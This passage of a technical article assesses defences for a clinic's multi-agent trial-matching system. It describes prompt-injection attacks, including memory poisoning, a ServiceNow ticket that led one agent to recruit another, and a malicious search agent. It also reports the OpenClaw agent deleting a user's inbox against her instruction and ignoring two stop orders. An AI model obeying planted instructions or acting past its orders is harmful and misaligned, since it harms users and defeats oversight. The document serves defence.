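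The damage from that point depended on the role's permissions. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the researchers could download other agents' source code, call agents that were not meant to be public, read users' private conversations and retrieve stored passwords for connected services. They also planted instructions in other agents' long-term memory. The stolen credentials expire within hours, but the planted instructions remain. According to Cornelißen, a narrow role would have confined the damage to the compromised agent.

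Limits in the tool list or the tools' code could have helped only before the credentials left the platform, because after that the attacker no longer needed the agent. The web-request tool didn't need to reach an address inside its own machine, and a list of permitted sites would have stopped that route. But the researchers got the same result with a tool for running commands, which such a list wouldn't limit.

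Unit 42 had found a similar problem before Zenity published. AgentCore's starter toolkit generated a role that let any agent read every other agent's memories in the account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates Unit 42's report to April 2026 and gives AWS's reply that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is sound, but a developer who relies on the default may not know that it applies.

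Zenity reported the broad role to AWS in January 2026 and found it unchanged in June. By 29 September AWS had narrowed the role so that agents using it could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve the stored passwords. AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls it "expected and documented behavior". Either way, a clinic that set up its agents before the change should check which role they use.

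If the trial matcher ran beside the clinic's billing and appointment agents, each agent should have its own role. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, which limits what an agent's role can allow even if someone later widens the agent's own permissions.

### What role scoping stopped in tests

Paul and Nandy gave each agent in their six-agent system access to its own tools only. The retrieval agent could query documents but not run code, for example, and the code agent could run code but not open compliance databases. A gateway between the agents and the tools enforced the rules, which the agents couldn't change. Paul and Nandy report that this stopped every attempt at privilege escalation they observed. Their success rates for the attacks look much less impressive:

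| Route of the attack | Without role scoping | With role scoping |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 34% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator's routing and results | 28% | 16% |

Weighting the four rates by the number of attempts gives an overall attack success rate of about 31% without role scoping and 26% with it. Role scoping alone stopped roughly one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

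Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Privilege escalation here means calling a tool outside the agent's role, which the gateway makes impossible. But the success rates count any action outside an agent's permitted scope, and some of those actions don't require a forbidden tool. For example, an agent might approve a document it should have rejected, or pass work to the wrong specialist. The success rate for attacks through user input didn't change, which suggests that few or none of them depended on a forbidden tool. Paul and Nandy don't report how many attempts they classed as privilege escalation, so "every attempt" could be a small number.

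The trial matcher already passes this kind of test, since only the matching agent has an update tool and it needs one to do its job. The receptionist's edit still succeeds because the agent misuses a tool that belongs to its role. Assigning tools to roles would therefore not have protected patient 2041's diagnosis, whereas the limit on fields does.

### Rules about where a call came from

More ambitious access control also considers what led to a tool call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework of this kind called SEAgent. For each request, SEAgent keeps a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases involved, and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to it against a set of policies and can block the call or ask the user whether to allow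 it.

The policies rely on labels for what each tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether the output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. One policy blocks a write of moderate or high sensitivity if there is unfiltered outside content anywhere on the path. A hidden instruction on a web page could still redirect every model along the path, but the write wouldn't run.

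In AgentDojo benchmark tests with instructions planted in tool outputs, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent's policy checks took less than 6 milliseconds on average. It wrongly blocked none of the harmless tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% (two tasks) of those that used three or more.

In both of those tasks, an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The clinic's trial matcher does much the same thing in normal use, since it reads trial listings from the web and then writes to a patient's record. SEAgent's policy would block it every time unless the developer labelled the search tool as trusted. Ji and colleagues suggest that label for Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Trusting an official trial registry is more justified, but a hidden instruction in a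 registry entry would then no longer trigger the policy.

SEAgent is also less suited to dishonest users than to hostile content. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation relative to the user's request. If *q* is the request and *T(q)* the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, an action τ is an escalation when

τ ∉ T(q)

The receptionist asked for the diagnosis to change, so on a strict reading the edit belongs to T(q) and isn't an escalation. It would be an escalation if measured against the clinic's intended task. Ji and colleagues list malicious users among the threats, but their remedy, which they didn't test experimentally, is to keep each user's history separate. This would stop a guest in a smart home from slipping an instruction into the owner's session, but it wouldn't stop a receptionist from typing one into her own.

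The evidence for a pipeline like the clinic's has other gaps. Ji and colleagues tested attacks passed from one agent to another only in a smart-lock case study. They measured performance in multi-agent systems with labels and policies switched off, so those results are of little use for estimating false alarms. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches, the reverse of default-deny, so a developer who adds a tool and forgets to label or restrict it may get no protection for it.

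### What the limits cost

Narrow tools make a system less flexible. If the clinic later wants the trial matcher to record that a patient has declined a trial, the developer has to write another tool, extend the database permission and test both. With the general update tool, a user could have just asked the agent to record it. The nurse who noticed the missing allergy still has to report it elsewhere, even though she is right and the old system would have added it for her.

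The configuration also grows with the number of agents. Three agents and one write permission are easy to review by hand, but a company with hundreds of agents needs software to do it. A broad default role is tempting because it avoids this work. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reports that AWS's Greenlight system uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls. Someone must first write the rules, and such a check can then find permissions that break them.

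Limiting what an agent can do doesn't prevent harm from the actions it is still allowed to take. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a smart-home owner asks an agent to let in a daughter, using the ID in a recent message. The message contains an attacker's text with a different ID, so the agent lets in a stranger. Limiting the agent's tools wouldn't help, because it calls the right ones in the right order, but the program could accept only IDs that the owner had already registered.

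Permitted tools can also do harm in combination. OWASP warns that an agent may retrieve sensitive data with one tool and disclose it through another, even if each tool enforces its own restrictions. In the trial matcher, the matching agent reads a patient's record into the shared message list, and the web-search agent can then copy details from it into a search on a public site. The search tool could prevent this by accepting only a condition, an age range and a country, each from a fixed list, but staff would then be unable to search for anything not on the lists.

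Despite these measures, a user could cause a false trial match and then repeat the attack to cause many more. The tool could limit writes to a few matches per request and a few dozen per login each day. It should also store the login and the run with each match, so that the clinic can find and remove everything a misled agent wrote for one user without affecting other records.

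## Checking plans and messages between agents

A check on the user's message covers only some of the text that reaches the trial matcher. Text also comes from trial web pages, patient records, and the models' own output. Because the agents share one message list, a hidden instruction on a web page reaches the matching agent without going through that check if the web-search agent's summary retains it.

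In Paul and Nandy's tests, the most effective attack through messages between agents was planting instructions in one agent's output for the next agent to follow, which succeeded in 36% of attempts. Messages that imitated system text succeeded in 34%.

### Who may write to the shared state

In *ShadowCart*, Mussiba (2026) built a small shopping pipeline in LangGraph to show how much its agents rely on unverified data from each other. A search agent finds a product and returns it with the seller's account and a delivery address, and a checkout agent pays through a mock payment system. Mussiba replaced the search agent with a package that behaved normally for three sessions, then supplied an attacker's account and address. The checkout agent read both from the shared state and paid. Two of the five orders went to the attacker, but all five appeared successful to the user.

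The attack shows the harm that can follow when any node may update any channel. It came from a malicious software package, not prompt injection, so it isn't evidence of how often planted text would have the same effect. Mussiba also found no check on who writes a field in AutoGen or CrewAI, two other frameworks for building agents.

A developer can add one by wrapping every node in ordinary code. For the trial matcher it might look like this:

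```
may_write = {
    "coordinator": {"assignment", "reply"},
    "web_search":  {"trials"},
    "matching":    {"match_result"},
}

def guarded(name, node):
    def run(state):
        update = node(state)
        extra = set(update) - may_write[name]
        if extra:
            log_violation(name, extra)
            raise RuntimeError("This agent may not write that field.")
        return update
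    return run
```

The developer sets each agent's name when building the graph, so no model can use another agent's name. With this wrapper, the web-search agent could no longer overwrite the channel that holds the patient's number.

Mussiba's defence includes the same kind of rule, and also requires the seller to appear on a list of trusted accounts and the address to match the one the user normally gives. The defence blocked both fraudulent orders, but the log records violations of only the seller and address rules. The forged account did not violate the first rule because it was inside search results, which the search agent had permission to write.

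An agent with permission to write a field can therefore still write a bad value in it. The trial matcher also needs a value check, for example one that looks up each trial's number in the official registry. Mussiba points out that an attacker could get around a value check by getting a plausible seller account onto the trusted list beforehand. The defence's perfect score is also based on only five orders.

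### When one agent recruits another

Some products let agents call on one another without the developer planning it. AppOmni, a security monitoring company, tested this on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business software (The Hacker News, November 2025). Now Assist agents can look for other agents to do work they can't do themselves. By default, ServiceNow groups agents published to the same channel into one team and lets them discover each other.

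AppOmni used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could reach. One reads support tickets and categorises them, and the other can read, create and change records. An ordinary user could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it couldn't do that alone. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text to where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

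The second agent had more powerful tools, but the greater rights came from the administrator, because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. In another test, AppOmni got an agent to assign the administrator role to a malicious user. ServiceNow confirmed that this behavior was intended and updated its documentation.

Checking the administrator's message would not have caught this, because that message was harmless. AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't reach one that changes records. LangGraph is safer by default in this respect, because an agent can call another only if the developer has built that connection.

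### Which layouts are more exposed

Freedom to delegate also raised the risk in *Agent-Fence*, a comparison of eight agent frameworks that Puppala, Hossain and colleagues presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium. They ran the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, in each framework and attacked it in 14 ways over many turns. They counted a break when they could see in the log that an agent had overstepped its authority, adopted a planted goal or given a wrong answer traceable to the attack.

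| Framework | Average break rate |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | 29% |
| LlamaIndex | 34% |
| Open-Researcher | 36% |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% |
| OpenDevin | 42% |
| BabyAGI | 45% |
| CrewAI | 48% |
| AutoGPT | 51% |

Puppala and colleagues attribute the higher rates to wider access to tools, more retries and weaker separation between planning, memory and tools. Attacks on delegation succeeded in 18% of runs under standard settings and 46% under more permissive ones. Turning off persistent memory in two of the agents reduced successful attacks through poisoned search results and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

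LangGraph's first place is only mildly reassuring for the clinic. LangGraph leaves the layout to the developer, so the score describes one way of using it, and the tested agents answered research questions rather than changing records. The paper is also inconsistent about direct prompt injection, the attack that matters most here. The text gives an average below 20%, but the table marks all eight frameworks as exposed, a label that the paper defines as requiring at least 30%.

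### Typed hand-offs

In a typed hand-off, one agent passes the next a set of fixed fields instead of prose. Each field has a permitted kind of value, and ordinary code rejects anything else before the next agent runs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use this in several of their ten case studies. In one, where a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor, they conclude that a summary with only fixed fields and no open-ended text cannot carry a planted instruction.

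In the trial matcher, the web-search agent could pass on only a trial number in the registry's format, a minimum and maximum age, and whether the trial is recruiting. The coordinator could send the matching agent only one action, "match". The receptionist's correction of patient 2041's diagnosis would then stop at the coordinator, because no field can carry it. Typed hand-offs are among the few methods that work against both hostile user messages and hostile web pages.

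Typed fields work only if the free text doesn't also reach the agents another way. If the matching agent still reads the shared message list, it sees the receptionist's exact words. The developer has to give each agent only the fields meant for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a related measure context minimisation. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the program removes the customer's message before a model writes the reply.

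Trial entry criteria are harder to put in typed fields. A criterion such as "no insulin in the past three months unless the dose was stable" doesn't fit into a number or yes-or-no field, and the matching agent has to read it. But a text field for criteria could also carry injected instructions, which the typed fields blocked.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call map-reduce. The program starts a separate model without tools for each trial and gives it that trial's criteria and the relevant parts of the record. The model may answer only "eligible", "not eligible" or "unclear", and ordinary code collects the answers. A hostile trial listing could still cause a false "eligible" for its own trial, but it couldn't affect other trials, change the record or send the patient's details anywhere. This requires one model call per trial. A doctor also has to read the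 criteria of any trial on the final list, since a well-formed answer can be wrong.

A related design, the dual LLM pattern, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. A quarantined model without tools reads the text and stores its result in a named variable. A privileged model can pass the variable to a tool, but only ordinary code looks up the contents. This works for a task such as "send the report to the address in this email", but not for one where the next step depends on what the text says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tries to overcome this limitation by using data types in place of opaque variables.

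### Signed messages and records of origin

A digital signature lets the receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Paul and Nandy had each agent sign its messages and attach a record of the message's author, its task and every earlier contributor. Receiving agents set unsigned messages aside. Paul and Nandy report that signing took about 3 milliseconds per message and cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%.

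That result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Paul and Nandy tested four kinds of attack between agents, 50 times each, and say that signing prevents three of them. The fourth floods an agent with text until its standing instructions fall out of the model's context window. Without signing, it succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts (28%). If signing had no effect on this attack, those 14 successes alone would be 7% of all 200 attempts.

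A more basic problem is that an agent misled by injected instructions still signs its messages. Paul and Nandy describe an attacker who controls some of the content that agents read but not the agents themselves, so a malicious message between agents must come from a genuine agent that has read something misleading. They correctly argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but the instructions don't need to, because the agent signs whatever its model writes. A drop of 91% would make sense if the testers had inserted unsigned messages directly into the channel, but they don't describe how the messages got there.

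The other results fit this doubt, since attacks through user input and tool outputs succeeded exactly as often with signing alone as before. Signatures would not have helped in the two cases above either, because Mussiba's malicious search agent was a proper member of its pipeline and would have had a valid key, and ServiceNow's record agent received a request that really came from another agent.

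Signing is still worthwhile when agents run on different servers or belong to different companies, because it stops an outsider from inserting or altering messages in transit. The trial matcher is a single program that already tracks which node returned each update, so signatures would add very little.

The record of origin could be more useful if the program applied a rule to it. For example, the matching agent might accept an assignment only if everything that contributed to it came from the clinic's staff or the coordinator, so text from a trial's web page could never count as an assignment. A stricter rule that blocked any write influenced by web content would prevent nearly every legitimate match. SEAgent had the same problem with its path-based policy.

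Ordinary code should keep the record, because a misled model may misreport its sources. But even a perfect record would show nothing wrong with the receptionist's edit, because a member of staff asked for it, the coordinator assigned the work and the matching agent did it.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Another approach is to decide what the agents will do before they read anything from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. In their plan-then-execute pattern, the model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to a boss, the list is "read the calendar" and "send an email to the boss's address". A hostile calendar entry can change the email's content, but it can't add a recipient or another action.

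Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give no attack rates for their six patterns, but others have tested a system that follows one of them. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a privileged model writes the plan as a short computer program. The program can call tools and passes untrusted text to a quarantined model. Further checks control where each piece of data may go.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *VIGIL* that none of 949 attacks planted in ordinary content succeeded against CaMeL. But the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 80% to 47% with Qwen3-max and from 65% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) similarly found in *Agent-Sentry* that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed 31% of harmless tasks. It took about 27 seconds per task, roughly six times as long as their own system.

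The result was worse still on tasks that unfold as the agent works. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which some instructions the agent finds along the way are legitimate and helpful. It concludes that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggle on these tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites AgentDyn's figures for CaMeL, which show that no attacks succeeded with any model, but this means little because the agent completed no tasks either.

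The clinic should lose much less, because its trial matcher follows nearly the same steps each time, while these benchmarks cover a wide variety of tasks. What the matcher finds on a web page should not change those steps. A developer can therefore write the plan once, with LangGraph's fixed edges, and leave no routing decision to a model. This removes the kind of decision that Paul and Nandy influenced when they got a coordinator to send work to the wrong agent in 32% of attempts.

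Attackers can corrupt a fixed plan through tool descriptions, which the planning model has to read. When Lin and colleagues added false "system rules" to tool descriptions, about 45% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The clinic writes its own tools, so it would face this risk only if it added someone else's.

### Checking each step as it comes

Other systems let the agent choose its actions as it goes, but check each one before it runs. This keeps more flexibility, because the agent can still change its next step after a failed search or an unexpected result.

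In VIGIL, a model derives a rough outline of the work and a set of limits from the user's request. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments go only to merchants. VIGIL also rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency. The agent then explores several possible next steps without carrying them out. A verifier rejects any step that breaks a limit or isn't needed for the request, and the agent tries another. The verifier is the most important part of the defense. Without it, attacks through tools succeeded in 45% of cases instead of 8%.

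AgentVisor, by Ying and colleagues, uses a second model to audit each tool call. The auditor receives the system prompt, the user's message and a summary of earlier steps, but no outside content, so instructions in a web page can't reach it directly. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If the call fails the audit, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to correct it. The corrected call runs without another audit, which is a risk when the tool can change a record.

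Agent-Sentry records where each argument in a tool call came from and compares the pattern with those it learned from legitimate earlier runs. It allows known values from trusted sources, and a language model decides the cases that remain unclear, which are about 3% of actions in the main version. For example, a list of approved addresses would always let an agent email a familiar contact, but Agent-Sentry can block the email if the address came from a suspicious calendar entry and the user never asked to write to anyone.

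The table compares the published results. Lin and colleagues measured both CaMeL and VIGIL. Where the table gives two figures for either, the first is for Qwen3-max and the second is for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentVisor's figures are for GPT-4o.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Same agent, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, planted content | 0%; 0% | 47%; 31% | 80%; 65% |
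| CaMeL, poisoned tools | 25%; 28% | as above | as above |
| VIGIL, planted content | 0.3%; 0.2% | 74%; 41% | 80%; 65% |
| VIGIL, poisoned tools | 8%; 12% | as above | as above |
| AgentVisor, planted content (AgentDojo) | at most 1.7% | 85% | 85% |
| AgentVisor, user's message (OpenPromptInjection) | 0% | 91% | 94% |
| Agent-Sentry, planted content (AgentDojo and AgentDyn) | 7% | 87% | 100% |

Agent-Sentry's row isn't directly comparable with the others because its test replays recorded runs, and counts only attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and harmless runs that had completed. Sequeira and Iqbal's headline figures are better, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, but they come from testing the rules on the same runs used to fit them. The table uses their results on runs held back from fitting. When they fitted the same rules to their own, larger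 set of runs and tested on these benchmarks, Agent-Sentry allowed only 79% of harmless runs.

VIGIL's effect on harmless tasks depends heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lost more than a third of them, which Lin and colleagues call a moderate trade-off. VIGIL was weakest against tools simply advertised as better versions of ordinary ones. With Gemini, 38% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 54% without any defence.

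Most of the models in these tests are from 2025 or earlier. The newest models resist planted instructions far better on their own, so these systems would probably help less today, but the delays and failed tasks they cause might not decrease as much.

### A faithful plan for the wrong task

CaMeL, VIGIL and Agent-Sentry have the same limit as RETA and SEAgent: they take the user's request as the standard of what should happen, so they protect an improper request as faithfully as a proper one. Given the receptionist's message and the trial matcher's original tools, a planning model that did its job perfectly would write something like this:

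```
trials = search_trials("type 2 diabetes")
update_record(2041, "diagnosis", "type 2 diabetes")
record = read_record(2041)
for trial in trials:
    if isolated_model("Does the patient qualify?", record, trial) == "yes":
        update_record(2041, "trial matches", trial.id)
```

CaMeL would run the second line as written and keep web pages from interfering with it. VIGIL bases its limits solely on the request, so it would allow the change of diagnosis she asked for. One of Agent-Sentry's rules treats an action as more trustworthy when its sensitive values appear word for word in the user's message, and Sequeira and Iqbal list the user among the parties they trust. These defenses would treat instructions in an email that a doctor pastes in the same way.

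Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that plan-then-execute doesn't stop injections in the user's prompt. Two of their other patterns, context minimisation and the action selector, partly stop them. With the action selector, the model can only pick from a list of predefined actions and never reads their results. Both patterns depend on the developer deciding beforehand which actions exist.

AgentVisor is the only tested system with a check aimed at hostile users. Its auditor first compares the tool with the system prompt, and when Ying and colleagues removed that comparison, the success rate of direct injection rose from 0% to 39%. However, their direct attacks asked for a different language task, not a change to a record. As they define it, the comparison also covers only which tool the agent wants to call, not the arguments. The trial matcher's general update tool belongs to the matching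 agent's role, so the receptionist's edit could well pass. The two remaining checks compare the call with her own message, which it matches exactly.

AgentVisor's handling of mixed requests is still worth copying. When it only blocked bad calls, agents under direct attack completed none of their legitimate tasks, because every message contained both a proper request and an improper one. When it also explained the problem and let the agents try again, they completed 86%. In the receptionist's case, the agent would give her the list of trials but not make the edit.

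Comparing the plan with the clinic's table of intended tasks, as well as with the request, remedies the central problem. If the plan is a list of tool calls, ordinary code can make this comparison before the first call runs. The table doesn't allow anyone to change a diagnosis, so the code would reject the second line no matter who asked for it.

That check would let the first line through, because searching for type 2 trials is permitted. Preventing this requires the fix already suggested for false matches, in which the program fills in the condition from the record. The user's message then supplies only a patient number and perhaps a few preferences, such as the distance to the trial site. A nurse who wants to browse trials without naming a patient needs a second fixed plan, and the system politely refuses any request that fits neither plan. This removes most of the coordinator's freedom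 to interpret requests, which was much of the reason for using a language model there.

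## Asking a person to confirm before a record changes

Narrow tools stop the receptionist's edit, but they also stop the nurse who noticed a missing allergy from correcting the record through the trial matcher. If the clinic wants the matcher to accept corrections, it can add a tool that proposes a change to one of a few named fields and use action confirmation, where a person approves each proposal before the record changes. The last row of the clinic's task table would then allow changes to those fields only with approval.

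### Why telling the agent to ask is not enough

The easiest way to get a confirmation is to tell the agent to ask for one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything. TechBriefly (2026) reports a smaller loss, of more than 200 emails.

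In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens earlier text to fit the model's context window. The shortened version left out her instruction. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all. Whatever the exact cause, no code checked the model's decision before the delete function ran.

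Her orders to stop the agent also depended on the model obeying them. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she told it to stop twice, in different words, and then had to kill the processes on the computer. Afterwards the agent saved the confirmation rule in a memory file that compaction doesn't touch. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it.

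Yue's case involved no attacker, but a hostile user of the trial matcher could try to cause the same loss by pasting in very long documents, much as in the flooding attack that Paul and Nandy tested. An attacker can also change the rule itself. AHEAD's *When Your Agent Goes Rogue* (2026) describes how someone fed a purchasing agent small "clarifications" over three weeks, until it believed that purchases under $500,000 needed no human review. These messages could not have changed a limit set in code.

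### How LangGraph pauses a run

LangGraph developers can enforce a pause in code. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes one way to do this with middleware, code that runs between the model's output and the tool. The developer lists the tools that need approval, and a person can approve each call, edit its arguments or reject it with a reason. Tools missing from the list run without a pause, so if a developer adds a write tool and forgets to list it, the agent can change records without approval.

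The other way is to put the pause inside the tool, where it applies no matter which agent makes the call. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains the function for this, `interrupt`. The clinic's correction tool could use it as follows:

```
# Saved by the program before any model runs:
#   session.login, session.patient, session.message

tool request_correction(field, new_value):    # the model supplies these
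    if field not in {"diagnosis", "allergies"}:
        return "Refused: this field is closed to corrections."
    current = read_field(session.patient, field)

    answer = interrupt({                      # the run stops here
        "patient": session.patient, "field": field,
        "old": current, "new": new_value,
        "asked_by": session.login, "request": session.message})

    if answer["decision"] != "approve":
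        return "Rejected. Do not try again."
    if current != answer["old_value_shown"]:
        return "Refused: the record has changed since the request."
    write_as(answer["approver"], session.patient, field, new_value)
    return "Corrected."
```

For the receptionist's message about patient 2041, the run would go like this:

1. The matching agent calls the tool with the field "diagnosis" and the value "type 2 diabetes".
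2. The tool reads the current diagnosis and reaches `interrupt`. LangGraph saves the state under the thread's ID and stops the run. The diagnosis is still type 1.
3. The clinic's program shows the details to an approver. LangGraph waits indefinitely, and the saved state survives a server restart if the checkpointer writes to a database.
4. The program sends the approver's answer back with the same thread ID. LangGraph restarts the node from its first line, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer.
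5. The tool writes the new diagnosis, or returns the rejection to the model and changes nothing.

The write has to come after the pause because the node restarts when the run resumes. The restart also makes the tool read the diagnosis a second time, so it can check whether someone changed the record while the request was waiting. If a single node both calls the model and pauses, LangGraph calls the model again after the approval, and the model may produce a different value from the one the approver saw. The model call and the pause therefore belong in separate nodes. When a coordinator calls the matching agent as a tool, the coordinator's node restarts as well, and any write it made before that call would happen twice.

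Ordinary error handling can cancel the pause. `interrupt` works by raising an exception, the signal a program uses for errors. If a developer wraps the call in code that catches every exception, that code will catch this one too, and the run will continue.

The middleware can run a tool call that a person has rejected. Developers can add a rule that pauses only some calls, and LangGraph evaluates the rule again when the run resumes. Suppose the rule pauses a correction only if the same login has already made three that day, and a clerk rejects the fourth the next morning. The count is back to zero by then, so the rule no longer requires a pause, and LangGraph ignores the rejection and runs the tool.

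The middleware's fourth option, "respond", is meant for tools that put a question to a person. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. A clerk who responded "no, leave it" would stop the change, but the coordinator might tell the receptionist that the record had been changed. LangChain also advises keeping edits to a tool call small, because the model may run the tool again after a heavy edit. For patient records, it's simpler to offer only approval and rejection, and to let the clerk make any other change in the records system.

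A pause also delays the receptionist's list of trials, because the coordinator can't finish its answer until the matching agent is done. If approvals take hours, the tool could instead queue the proposal and let the run end. Ordinary code would make the change once someone approved it, with no model involved.

### What the approver has to see

By default, the middleware shows an approver the tool's name and arguments. For this tool, the approver would see "diagnosis" and "type 2 diabetes" but nothing that identifies the patient, because the program, not the model, supplies that information. The developer can replace the default description with a function that looks up the missing details.

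| On the screen | For the receptionist's request | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Patient 2041, with name and date of birth | Records database |
| Old value | Type 1 diabetes, with the date and author of the entry | Records database |
| New value | Type 2 diabetes | The tool call that is waiting to run |
| Who asked | The receptionist's name and role, and whether her own login allows the change | Login session |
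| Original request | Her message, word for word | A copy saved before any model ran |

Nothing on the confirmation screen comes from a model's account of what it is about to do, because that account can be as misleading as the plan in SplxAI's attack on LangManus. Seeing the user's original request helps the approver notice when the agents have gone beyond it, or when it contains pasted text that doesn't sound like the sender. The request can also contain a persuasive story, so the screen should label it as the user's words and link to the laboratory results, which can settle whether the change is right.

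### Who should confirm

The user is the easiest person to ask because she is already there. Whether her approval is useful depends on which of the three kinds of user she is.

| Who sends the message | If the sender confirms | If someone responsible for the record confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist who wants a false diagnosis on the record | She approves it | The approver can stop it by checking the laboratory result |
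| Nurse who noticed a missing allergy | She approves it, rightly or wrongly | The approver can check it and make it official |
| Doctor who pasted in an email with a hidden instruction | She probably rejects a change she never wanted | The approver can reject it, but has to work out where it came from |

OWASP advises developers to check that the person submitting a prompt is authorised for the action, and developers can use the same check to choose who confirms a change. If the requester's login allows the change, her confirmation is enough. A dishonest doctor gains nothing from the matcher here, because she could make the same edit in the records system. If the requester's login doesn't allow the change, the request goes to someone whose login does, such as a records clerk or the patient's own doctor. The receptionist's correction would go to a clerk, and so would the nurse's allergy entry,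 unless nurses may enter allergies themselves.

LangGraph doesn't check who approved a change. It resumes a run when a program supplies the thread's ID and an answer, so the clinic's program has to establish who gave the answer. As with the requester, it should identify the approver by a login, not by anything in the chat. The approver should log in on a separate approval page.

In the sample code, the tool writes the change with the approver's login, much as Hardy proposed for the compiler, so the pipeline's own database account doesn't need permission to change a diagnosis. If a bug skipped the pause for confirmation, the tool would have no approver's login to use, and the database would reject the edit.

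### How carefully people approve

OWASP lists Overwhelming Human in the Loop as threat T10. An attacker exploits the limits of human attention, for example by sending so many requests, or such complicated ones, that the reviewer stops examining them. Frequent confirmation requests can have the same effect even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

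The best figures on how people respond to confirmation prompts come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve everything automatically, without looking at individual prompts, in about 20% of sessions when they are new to Claude Code and in over 40% by their 750th session.

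Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. The blog Hyrax reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. The commands were disguised, so the testers' difficulty was partly in understanding them. A clerk who sees "type 1" beside "type 2" can understand the change more easily, but she still has to find out which is true. Anthropic sells the product and published these results to support making auto mode the default, so independent tests would be welcome.

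Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. Users may also reject more plans because a plan contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so a rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous. Both explanations favour asking rarely, about something large enough to be worth reading.

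A classifier still couldn't replace the clinic's clerk, because, like an input filter, it can't tell whether a new diagnosis is true.

### One day of approvals at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's staff make 40 requests a day, five days a week. Each request leads to one search, one reading of a record and two notes of matching trials. One request in 20 also contains a correction, and one correction a week is improper. A routine approval takes 30 seconds, but approving a correction takes three minutes because the approver has to open a letter or a laboratory result.

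| What needs approval | Approvals a day | Time a day | Improper requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 162 | 86 minutes | 1 in 810 |
| Every write | 82 | 46 minutes | 1 in 410 |
| Corrections only | 2 | 6 minutes | 1 in 10 |

All three policies put the improper correction in front of a person. To see what the extra approvals might cost, suppose one clerk handles a whole day's approvals in a single sitting, catching 17% of improper requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. If the improper correction is equally likely to come at any point, the chance of catching it when every tool call needs approval is

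(50 × 17% + 112 × 5%) / 162 ≈ 9%

With corrections only, it would be 17%. For the reasons above, the clerk's real rates should be higher than the testers', but asking her to confirm every change would probably still make her worse at the one decision that matters.

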